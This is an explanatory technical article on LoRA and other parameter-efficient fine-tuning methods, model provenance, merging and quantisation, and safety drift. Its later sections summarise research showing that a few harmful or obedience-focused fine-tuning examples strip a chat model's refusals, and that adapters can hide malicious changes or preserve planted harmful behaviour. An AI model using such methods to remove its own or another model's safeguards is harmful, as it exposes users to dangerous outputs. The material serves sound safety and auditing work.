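# Provenance and behavioural change under parameter-efficient fine-tuning of foundation models

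## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and the provenance of a model

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a large pretrained AI model to a new task by training a small number of added or selected parameters and freezing the rest. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and a large language model has billions of them. The trained parameters are usually a few per cent of the total or less, and often fit in a file of a few megabytes. They can still change how the model writes, how well it performs a task and which requests it refuses.

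A developer tests a model, publishes the results and sets licence terms, and a bank reads those documents and approves the model for use. The results, terms and approval all apply to the original weights, but the bank's customers use a modified version because the bank, a contractor or a stranger who uploaded a modified copy has trained the model further. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who publish their weights must consider a whole distribution of possible variants before release, since there is no single deployed system to assess. The bank has only one variant to assess, but its test results are for a different model.

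### Foundation models, open weights and safety training

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data for others to adapt to many tasks. The developer of a language model first pretrains it on a huge body of text, then post-trains it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended.

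The refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, is the traditional measure of safety, but it is crude. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that a model can answer a dangerous question by explaining the risks and pointing to help, without giving anything a person could use to do harm. The refusal rate counts that answer as a failure, while a harmfulness score, which rates the content of the response, can rate it as safe.

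The base model is the specific version from which an adaptation starts. Some researchers reserve the term for a model that has only been pretrained, but the wider sense is more useful here because organisations commonly start from a version that already follows instructions and has had safety training, both of which the adaptation could weaken.

People usually obtain a base model for fine-tuning by downloading open weights or using a hosted fine-tuning service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but generally not its training data or training code, which is why Tse and colleagues distinguish it from "open source". The developer cannot recall the release or monitor how people use the copies, and safety training is its only safeguard that still applies after the download. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken that training even when nobody intends any harm. With a hosted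 service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and serves the model without handing over the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most commercial offerings include some fine-tuning access, so the gap between the tested model and the running one also arises with hosted models. Customers of a hosted service may be less able to close that gap than users of open weights, because they have no weight file to inspect and only the provider's version name to identify the model.

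Full fine-tuning is further training that may change every weight of the base model. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give a rule of thumb of about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters, so a fairly modest model of 8 billion parameters needs around 128 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning also produces another complete copy of the model for each new task. Parameter-efficient methods exist mainly to avoid these two problems, and their effect on record-keeping is unintended.

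### The LoRA update

The standard method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices, and each matrix multiplies the vector of numbers that passes through it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of such a matrix. LoRA leaves the matrix frozen and learns a correction to add to it:

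W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the frozen d × k matrix from the base model, and W' is the matrix that the adapted model effectively uses. Training changes two matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r is smaller than d and k. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W as a correction. The person who runs the training chooses the rank r, which is the number of independent directions the correction can use. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

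A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of a few billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries, all of which full fine-tuning may change. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and A has the same number, for a total of 131,072 trained numbers, or 0.78% of the original count. The general count is (d + k)r, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter.

Before training, A is usually filled with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so W' equals W and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Every later difference in behaviour comes from the training. A and B cannot both start at zero, because the gradient for each matrix has the other as a factor, so both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. With a random A, B changes at the first step, and A can change from the second.

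The factor α/r is part of the model, so identifying an adapted model requires the configuration file as well as the weights. A variant called rank-stabilised LoRA divides α by the square root of r instead. With α and r both at 16, the standard factor is 1 and the variant's is 4, so the same two trained matrices give a correction four times as strong under the variant. One setting in the configuration file determines which factor applies. *PEFT checkpoint format*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a popular library for this kind of training, suggests leaving that setting out if one does not know what it does. For an adapter trained with the variant at these values, following the advice would cut the correction to a quarter of its intended size.

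Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, by training rank-4 corrections to two of the attention matrices in each layer. This reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their arithmetic, a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapted models multiply easily because each new variant adds only 35 megabytes, which leaves little reason not to make one for each department or customer.

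### Other families of methods

"Adapter" first referred to one method, the bottleneck adapter, but now covers the small set of trained parameters that any of these methods produces. Bottleneck adapters are small networks, narrow in the middle, inserted between the frozen layers. The saved file holds their weights, typically 3 to 4% of the model's parameters according to *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026). These networks add steps to the computation, and Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21 to 30% on a medium-sized GPT-2 model handling one short request at a time.

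Prompt tuning and prefix tuning do not change the model's weights. Prompt tuning learns a few vectors that go before the user's input and are treated like words, though they match no actual words. Prefix tuning supplies learned vectors to the attention calculation in the model's layers. With either method, the file stores only the learned vectors, which take up some of the model's context length.

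IA3 learns vectors that rescale signals inside each layer. In an example from Hugging Face, an IA3 adapter for a BERT model (an older language model) is about 260 kilobytes, while the model itself is about 420 megabytes. Bias-only tuning, known as BitFit, trains and stores only the constants that a layer adds after its matrix multiplication, which are roughly 0.1% of all parameters.

QLoRA and DoRA are variants of LoRA. QLoRA keeps the frozen base model in a compressed form, usually 4 bits per weight, while it trains ordinary LoRA matrices at higher precision. This makes it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. QLoRA produces a normal LoRA file, but the matrices in it were trained with the compressed weights, which differ slightly from the full-precision weights of the same name. DoRA splits the change to a matrix into a direction, which it trains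 using LoRA, and a magnitude, which it trains as an additional vector. Its file is a LoRA file with that vector added for each adapted layer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes LoRA as standard, bottleneck adapters as rarely used, prompt and prefix tuning as niche, IA3 as deprecated and bias-only tuning as historical. Most of the evidence on how adapted models behave concerns LoRA because it is the most widely used of these methods.

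### Provenance as three questions

The provenance of a model is its documented or provable history. For an adapted model, that history consists of which weights and data were used and who carried out each step.

Answering "which weights" means identifying the exact base model and the exact adapter. A name is weak evidence, because a developer can upload new files under an old name. A hash is much stronger evidence. It is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from every byte of a file, and changing a single bit produces a completely different string. Adapter files do not have to include a hash of their base model. In the Hugging Face guide's examples, the configuration gives the base model's name but leaves the field for its revision empty. The guide recommends including the name but requires only the type of method and the list of matrices to modify, so a valid adapter can exist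 with no record of which model it belongs to.

Even an accurate base model name can mislead readers about which weights an adapter was trained on. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide describes initialization methods, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA, that change the base weights in memory before training begins. The adapter is then trained on weights that differ from the file on the developer's page. Someone who attaches the trained matrices to the original file without converting them first gets a different model from the one that was trained.

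It is harder to establish which data was used, because a LoRA file contains none of its training examples. If one person trains an adapter to summarise insurance claims and another trains one to remove refusals, using the same base model and settings, the two configuration files can be identical and the two weight files will have the same size and layout. The weight values will differ, but a person cannot tell from reading them what each adapter was trained to do. Few open-weight releases include the base model's training data either.

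A model's provenance includes the chain of people and organisations that worked on it. One company may develop the base model, a second train the adapter, a volunteer merge and compress the result, and a fourth party run it for customers. Any of them can change how the model behaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is unclear who should be held responsible for an open-weight model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. A signed record of each step would at least show who might be responsible.

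### One adapter in three forms of deployment

Suppose an insurer downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The file is about 16 gigabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter, and its hash matches the one on the developer's page. The insurer trains a rank-16 adapter on its own claims letters, modifying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers. The adapter has 8,388,608 trained parameters, about 0.1% of the number in the model, and its file is about 17 megabytes. The insurer can deploy it in three ways.

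When an adapter is loaded at run time, the server reads the base file, then the adapter file, and adds the adapter's correction during each calculation. The base file is unchanged, so its hash still matches the developer's, and a security check of that file alone will pass even though the model's behaviour has changed. The check would also pass if a malicious adapter replaced the insurer's. Several adapters can share one base. An older version of Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide shows a single batch of requests in which some go to the plain base model, some to a French adapter and some to a German one. Two customers can therefore be using different models on the same server at the same time, while the company's inventory lists only one. To establish later which model a particular customer used, the insurer would need the hashes of the base file, the adapter file and the configuration, and a log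 of which adapter was active for each request.

Because this form keeps the parts separate, the insurer can switch the adapter off, compare the outputs with and without it, and withdraw it without replacing the base.

**Merged.** The insurer computes W' once for each adapted matrix and saves the result as an ordinary model of 16 gigabytes. The merged model runs a little faster, as there is no separate correction to compute. Its hash no longer matches the developer's, and would not match if the adapter had changed one weight by the smallest possible amount. The mismatch proves that the file is different and gives no clue to how differently the model behaves. The merged file also has no adapter left in it to load, disable or examine. If the insurer throws away the 17-megabyte file and keeps no notes, the saved weights look like those of any other model of that type. (Some servers merge in memory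 at start-up and never save the result. For purposes of hashing, that is still the run-time case, because the base file on disk stays as it was.)

Merging can also change behaviour, because each merged weight is rounded to a value its format can store. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, these values are spaced roughly 0.4 to 0.8% of the weight's size apart, so a correction smaller than about half that gap is lost. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this effect on an adapter for Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The median correction was 1.5% of the gap. When they merged the adapter into the BF16 weights, only 2.6% of the corrections were large enough to change a weight, and 66% of the update, measured by its overall size, was lost.

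The part of the update that survived also differed in direction from the full trained update, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Whether a correction survives depends on its size relative to the weight it modifies, which has little to do with how much it matters to the task.

Quantising a merged model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, changes the hash again. This would happen even if the insurer had never trained anything, so a mismatch on a quantised file is not evidence of fine-tuning. The coarser number format also removes more of a small update. When Sandha and colleagues put the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed release, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93% of the update was lost, and no stored value changed in the 4-bit parts.

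Sandha and colleagues deliberately made this adapter small, and a larger one would keep more. The share that survived the BF16 merge also rose during training, from 7% early on to 38% at the end. These figures therefore don't predict how much of the insurer's adapter would survive. Still, when they trained a conventional LoRA adapter on the same data for comparison and merged it, most of its gain on benchmarks disappeared. An insurer that tests its adapter at run time and then ships a merged, quantised file is shipping a different model from the one it tested. To address this problem, Sandha and colleagues applied the rounding at every training step, so that training optimises the weights that will ship.

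The lost behaviour may not have come from the adapter. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports earlier findings that quantisation alone can erase safety behaviour while a standard measure of language quality stays good. Conversely, if an update were so small that every correction rounded away, the merged weights would be identical to the base weights, and the insurer would be running the developer's original model under the name of its own model.

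## What a low-rank update changes in a model's weights and capabilities

When most of an adapter survives merging, nearly every entry of the matrices it modifies changes slightly. A list of 16 million small differences isn't very informative, so researchers compare the singular vectors and singular values of the old and new matrices. This comparison shows the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly and whether training has added new ones.

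### Singular vectors and singular values

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Any matrix W can be split into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part takes the portion of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by σ, and sends the result out along the direction u. The σs are the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and the u and v vectors are the singular vectors, each of length 1. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has up to 4,096 parts, while a rank-16 LoRA correction has at most 16.

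A low-rank update can still dominate a matrix if its few components are strong. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix multiplies the horizontal component of a vector by 3 and leaves the vertical component unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Adding 5 to each of its four entries is a rank-1 update with a singular value of 10, directed along the diagonal. This raises the matrix's largest singular value from 3 to 12.1 and rotates the corresponding direction from horizontal to 39 degrees above horizontal.

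With more dimensions, a new direction can differ more from all the existing ones, as measured by cosine similarity. In two dimensions, every direction lies within 45 degrees of one of the axes, so it has a cosine of at least 0.71 with that axis. In 4,096 dimensions, the squares of a vector's cosines with the 4,096 perpendicular axes must add up to 1, so it cannot be perpendicular to all of them. But if it is spread evenly, each square is 1/4,096 and each cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the vector at 89.1 degrees from every axis. A random direction comes close to this, with a largest cosine of typically about 0.06.

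### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found what they call intruder dimensions among the top singular vectors of matrices trained with LoRA. An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

To detect intruders, one computes the singular vectors of the original and fine-tuned matrices and takes the ten from the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values. Any of these ten counts as an intruder if its similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix is below the cut-off. The model's total is the sum of the counts for all its matrices. The procedure needs both sets of weights but no training data.

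Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders, which are leading singular directions in the fine-tuned weights that are unlike any in the original weights. They tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning on six classification tasks, and LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning on code or mathematics. The LLaMA2 models trained with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to 256, but the mathematics model had none at rank 2,048. Four LoRA variants also produced intruders. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with a lenient cut-off. Their leading directions matched the original ones almost one to one, with similar singular values.

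LoRA produces intruders partly because of how it applies the gradient, the direction of change that training calculates. At the first step, full fine-tuning applies the gradient directly, whereas LoRA multiplies it by AᵀA, which confines the change to the r random input directions in A. The product BA also exaggerates differences in strength between directions, because the strengths of directions in the two matrices multiply. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed A with all its singular values equal and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply.

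### The link to forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge through later training. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured it in RoBERTa as the rise in prediction error on text like the model's original training data. Across stages of training and learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to task accuracy in either model.

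A high learning rate could cause both intruders and forgetting, so the team also intervened directly. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ and vectors u and v, and changed only its strength:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the fine-tuning update. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. For LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and task accuracy by 0.1%. For RoBERTa trained to spot duplicate questions at rank 8, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% with no loss of task accuracy. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting. Weakening an original direction of similar strength also increased it, so the benefit did not come from shrinking the matrix in general.

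This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting, though most of it remained in both examples. The repair can also reduce task accuracy. At rank 16, the same λ = 0.3 on the mathematics model removed 46.5% of the forgetting but also 15% of the task accuracy. With only 16 directions available, the intruder evidently contributed to performance on the task.

Intruder dimensions also accumulate with repeated fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning, especially at the lowest ranks. They see this as a reason to keep adapters separate instead of merging them one after another. The experiment used one small model, but companies commonly download a merged model, adapt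 it and merge again, often without knowing how many times others have already done so.

### A threshold for intruders

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears. They treat the strength of a finished adapter as a dial, s, and write the adapted matrix as W + sγBA, where γ is the usual factor α/r. At s = 0 the model is the base model, and at s = 1 the adapter has the strength it was trained with. The critical setting for each matrix is

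s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

The numerator θ̄, which depends only on the base weights, is the strength at which a new direction becomes an intruder in that matrix. In the denominator, σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the trained product, so γσ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction. An adapter with an s* of 0.65 has already passed the threshold as trained, while one with an s* of 3.8 would reach it only if its update were multiplied by 3.8.

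Calculating θ̄ takes three steps:

1. Compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the base matrix.
2. Choose a point z₀ just above the largest of them.
3. Compute z₀/(z₀² − σᵢ²) for every singular value and take the average. For a square matrix, θ̄ is 1 divided by this average. Other shapes need a small correction.

If all the other singular values are tiny, θ̄ is about σ₁, so a new direction must be about as strong as the strongest existing one. θ̄ is much smaller when many singular values lie just below z₀, because the average is then large. One can therefore tell before any training which matrices are easier to disturb.

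The formula gives a rough estimate because it assumes that the adapter's strongest direction is spread evenly over the base matrix's singular vectors, like the vector with cosine 1/64, and because the result depends on the choice of z₀. Setting z₀ equal to σ₁ would make step 3 divide by zero, so z₀ must differ from σ₁. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in ordinary language models.

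To test this, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256. For every adapted matrix, they varied the scale of the update over a hundredfold range in 25 settings and recorded where the first intruder appeared, using a cosine cut-off of 0.5. They ran 9,840 of these layer scans, one for each matrix in each adapter. Almost two thirds of the scans come from one model, OLMoE, which has 64 expert networks in each layer, but the averages give each adapter equal weight.

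The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices. This was no better than using a single constant for each adapter, set to the median of its measured thresholds, which scored 83%, although finding that constant requires running the scans first. Using σ₁ in place of θ̄ scored 71% and ordered the matrices slightly better than the formula did. The formula was better at identifying which matrices have an intruder at s = 1. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time. It also did about as well on six adapters that other people had trained by unknown methods.

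Real intruders usually appeared earlier than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. A refined version of the prediction, which averages two ways of choosing z₀, was accurate to within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this version after seeing their own results, but it also worked on the six outside adapters.

### Why the same recipe affects models differently

With the same training recipe at rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders at s = 1 was 0% for OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, 45% for Mamba and 91% for Mistral. A recipe that is safe for one base model therefore may not be safe for another of the same size.

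The recipe matters just as much. These are Xie and Alanwar's results for Mistral-7B adapters trained on mathematics, all with α set to twice the rank:

| Rank | Learning rate | Matrices with intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| 64 | 0.0002 | 66% |
| 64, rank-stabilised scaling | 0.0002 | 96% |
| 256 | 0.000025 | 0% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 3% |
| 256 | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.0002 | 91% |
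| 256 | 0.0008 | 100% |

The last five adapters have the same rank, number of trained parameters and file size. They differ only in learning rate, which is enough to change the share of affected matrices from none to all. An adapter's configuration file records the rank and α but usually not the learning rate.

In this table, intruders become more common as the rank rises, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer at high ranks. The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. In the RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as they raised the rank, while Xie and Alanwar kept it fixed.

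The threshold also helps explain why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The change to each matrix was spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest new direction in each matrix was typically below 1% of the threshold, and none reached it. LoRA puts a comparable amount of change into at most r directions, so each can be much stronger.

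### Turning up the strength of an adapter

Anyone who has an adapter can change its strength without retraining it, by editing α in the configuration file or setting a scale when loading it. Xie and Alanwar measured the effect using perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the adapters' tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely ones.

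| Adapter | Median s* | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Mamba-2.8b, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.00 | – | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.65 | – | 9.7 | 9,092 | – |

A model with a perplexity in the thousands can no longer predict ordinary English. Doubling the strength of the Qwen adapter has almost no effect, but doubling the strength of the Mistral adapter breaks the model. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity passed 1.5 times its base value was usually about 1.4 times the median measured threshold, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86.

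A configuration mistake can easily produce these strengths. For example, loading an ordinary rank-256 adapter with the rank-stabilised setting switched on makes the correction 16 times stronger.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether perplexity rose simply because the total change was larger. On the Mistral adapter, they strengthened only the matrices predicted to be past the threshold, and then only the others, keeping the total size of the change equal. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The gap was only about 1.5-fold on Qwen and Llama, so the location of the change matters most in models that are already fragile.

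They then used the threshold to cap α for each matrix in Mistral before training, so that the adapter's strongest direction would finish at about 70% of θ̄. The cap reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in perplexity, by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 64.6% without the cap and at least as high with it. The uncapped adapter lost 9.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and the cap prevented about half of that loss.

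In the control runs, one uniform cap on α worked about as well as separate caps for each matrix. Halving the learning rate worked better than either, because Mistral's original rate was too high. With the halved rate, perplexity rose by only 1.12 and the model scored 68.8% on GSM8K. The calculation is still useful for identifying such a model in advance, though this requires one earlier training run to estimate how strong the adapter will become. The cap changed almost nothing on Qwen, which was already well below its threshold.

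### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the task itself

For years the received view was that LoRA improved a model at its target task less than full fine-tuning did, but did less damage to its other abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in one set of experiments and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned less of the new domain than full fine-tuning and forgot less of what the model could already do.

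Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models with equal task accuracy and found that LoRA still generally forgot less than full fine-tuning, so it did not forget less simply because it had learned less. The exceptions were adapters trained at high learning rates, which had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. Adapters with α fixed at 8 also forgot much more than those with α set to twice the rank, although they reached the same task accuracy.

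Retaining more of the base model can be a disadvantage. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) notes that LoRA tends to preserve harmful behaviour that someone planted earlier, whereas full fine-tuning is more likely to overwrite it. The paper argues that low rank alone does not explain the difference.

The claim that LoRA learns less now needs qualifying, mainly because of *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Its researchers compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They searched for the best learning rate separately in every condition, because a setting that suits one method can handicap the other. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, they used one dataset of instructions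 and one of worked reasoning, and measured prediction error.

LoRA matched full fine-tuning step for step on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the rank was high enough. Low-rank adapters followed the same learning curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier work suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text carries roughly 1 bit per token for a language model. By these estimates, the insurer's adapter of 8.4 million parameters could hold about 17 million bits, enough to memorise some 17 million tokens of claims letters, and learning the letters' general style should take less capacity.

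Large batches, meaning many examples per training step, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. LoRA did worse, too, when applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done with GPT-3. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the other large matrices in each layer, with almost the same number of parameters.

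The "without regret" claim covers only how well each method learned the new task, because the experiments did not measure what the model lost elsewhere. The high learning rates that suit LoRA are also the most likely to produce intruder dimensions, so two models that perform equally well on the task can still differ in how much they have forgotten.

### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

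In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when trained this way on mathematics problems, with answers scored only on correctness.

Their explanation is based on how much information the training signal carries. In supervised training, every token of a worked example carries information, so a solution of several thousand tokens carries thousands of bits. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the only outside information is a right-or-wrong score, which carries at most one bit however long the answer is. Their run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores carried at most about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of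 bits.

The argument applies to common methods that learn from a single score at the end, but would not apply to one that also learned to predict its surroundings. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, named after the original, reports a partial replication. Over 500 steps, a rank-1 adapter on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 had the same reward curve as full fine-tuning.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which takes the leading singular vectors of each base matrix and remixes them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only the coefficient on each random matrix, and many of the model's matrices can share the same few coefficients. Training just 13 coefficients (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 coefficients raised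 it to 83%.

The size of the gain depends on the set-up. In a second series of experiments, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, which left little room to improve. Training the 13 parameters raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

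A 26-byte update can't hold much mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the base model, and training made the model use it. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models for similar gains, and suggest that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. The result might not carry over to a skill that the base model lacks.

### Results that disagree

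Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, tested more than twelve parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods with reinforcement learning. They started from models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. Average accuracy on mathematics was 40.5% before training, 42.5% with LoRA at rank 32, 44.9% with full fine-tuning and 46.6% with DoRA. Training only scaling vectors barely raised accuracy, and they report that rank 1 also limited improvement.

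That contradicts the rank-1 results above, but the experiments are not directly comparable. Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison, while Thinking Machines Lab and Morris and colleagues searched for the best rate in each case. The starting models may also have had fewer easy gains left.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found the opposite problem: high ranks failed. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, which had only been pretrained, on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, then dropped to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached 77.3%. With twice as many answers per training step, rank 64 also failed, at 8.7%, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost the same pattern.

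Thinking Machines Lab had used the same base model at rank 128 without collapse. Kazakov and Javat kept the learning rate and training length fixed across ranks and say that tuning them for each rank could move the point of failure. Their result is best read as a warning about reusing the same settings at a higher rank, which practitioners can easily do.

They also measured how many directions each update effectively used. Increasing the rank from 8 to 256 raised that number only from 4.7 to 18. The rank in a configuration file is the maximum number of directions, and a trained adapter can use far fewer.

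### Why neither rank nor parameter count limits the change

A small adapter can make a large difference to a model, so a low rank or small file size is not a sound reason for an organisation to skip most of its testing. A rank-1 correction has the form θuvᵀ, and nothing limits the size of θ. If u and v are the base matrix's leading singular vectors and θ is −σ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, the correction deletes the strongest direction in the matrix. Even when an adapter has only one trained number, which multiplies a fixed matrix, that number can be as large as training makes it.

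An adapter's rank limits how many directions can change in each weight matrix. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has no effect on inputs that lie within a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions. But real inputs rarely lie entirely within that subspace, and every layer passes its changes on to the next, so the limit on one matrix gives no useful limit on what the whole model does.

Some evidence suggests that low rank limits change in practice. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and measured how far their output probabilities moved from the base model's. The shift grew steadily with rank and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. On one model, a rank-16 adapter moved the probabilities about a tenth as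 far as full fine-tuning did. The runs lasted only 300 steps and used a single seed and fixed training settings. Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on this shift that rises with rank, learning rate and number of steps, but only for a simplified one-layer network.

A lower rank probably does mean less change if everything else stays the same, but adapters from different sources usually differ in other ways too. Yin and colleagues included PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts training from the base matrix's strongest directions instead of random ones. The PiSSA adapter had the same rank as their ordinary LoRA adapter, but average accuracy fell from 40.5% to 0.2%. Neither the rank nor the parameter count would have distinguished it from the ordinary adapter, which slightly improved the model.

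The 13-parameter result is more worrying for safety because it means a base model can have abilities that ordinary tests miss but very little training brings out. Some developers therefore fine-tune their open-weight models before testing them for dangerous capabilities. For example, in 2025 OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before deciding whether to release the weights.

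## How ordinary fine-tuning changes measured safety

If an insurer trains an adapter on claims letters, the resulting model may answer harmful requests that the base model would have refused, even though the insurer, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, was not trying to bring out dangerous abilities. Safety drift is a change in measured safety behaviour, in either direction, caused by fine-tuning. It varies widely between models and datasets, partly because of how researchers measure it.

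### The first evidence, from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after training, they tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every response for harm on a scale from 1 to 5.

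In one deliberate attack, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A second attack used ten examples that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to put obedience first, and it had much the same effect.

Qi and colleagues also trained the models on harmless data, including Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Safety got worse again, but less than after the attacks. This decline didn't require any harmful intent, and a developer who checked the training data for dangerous content would have found none.

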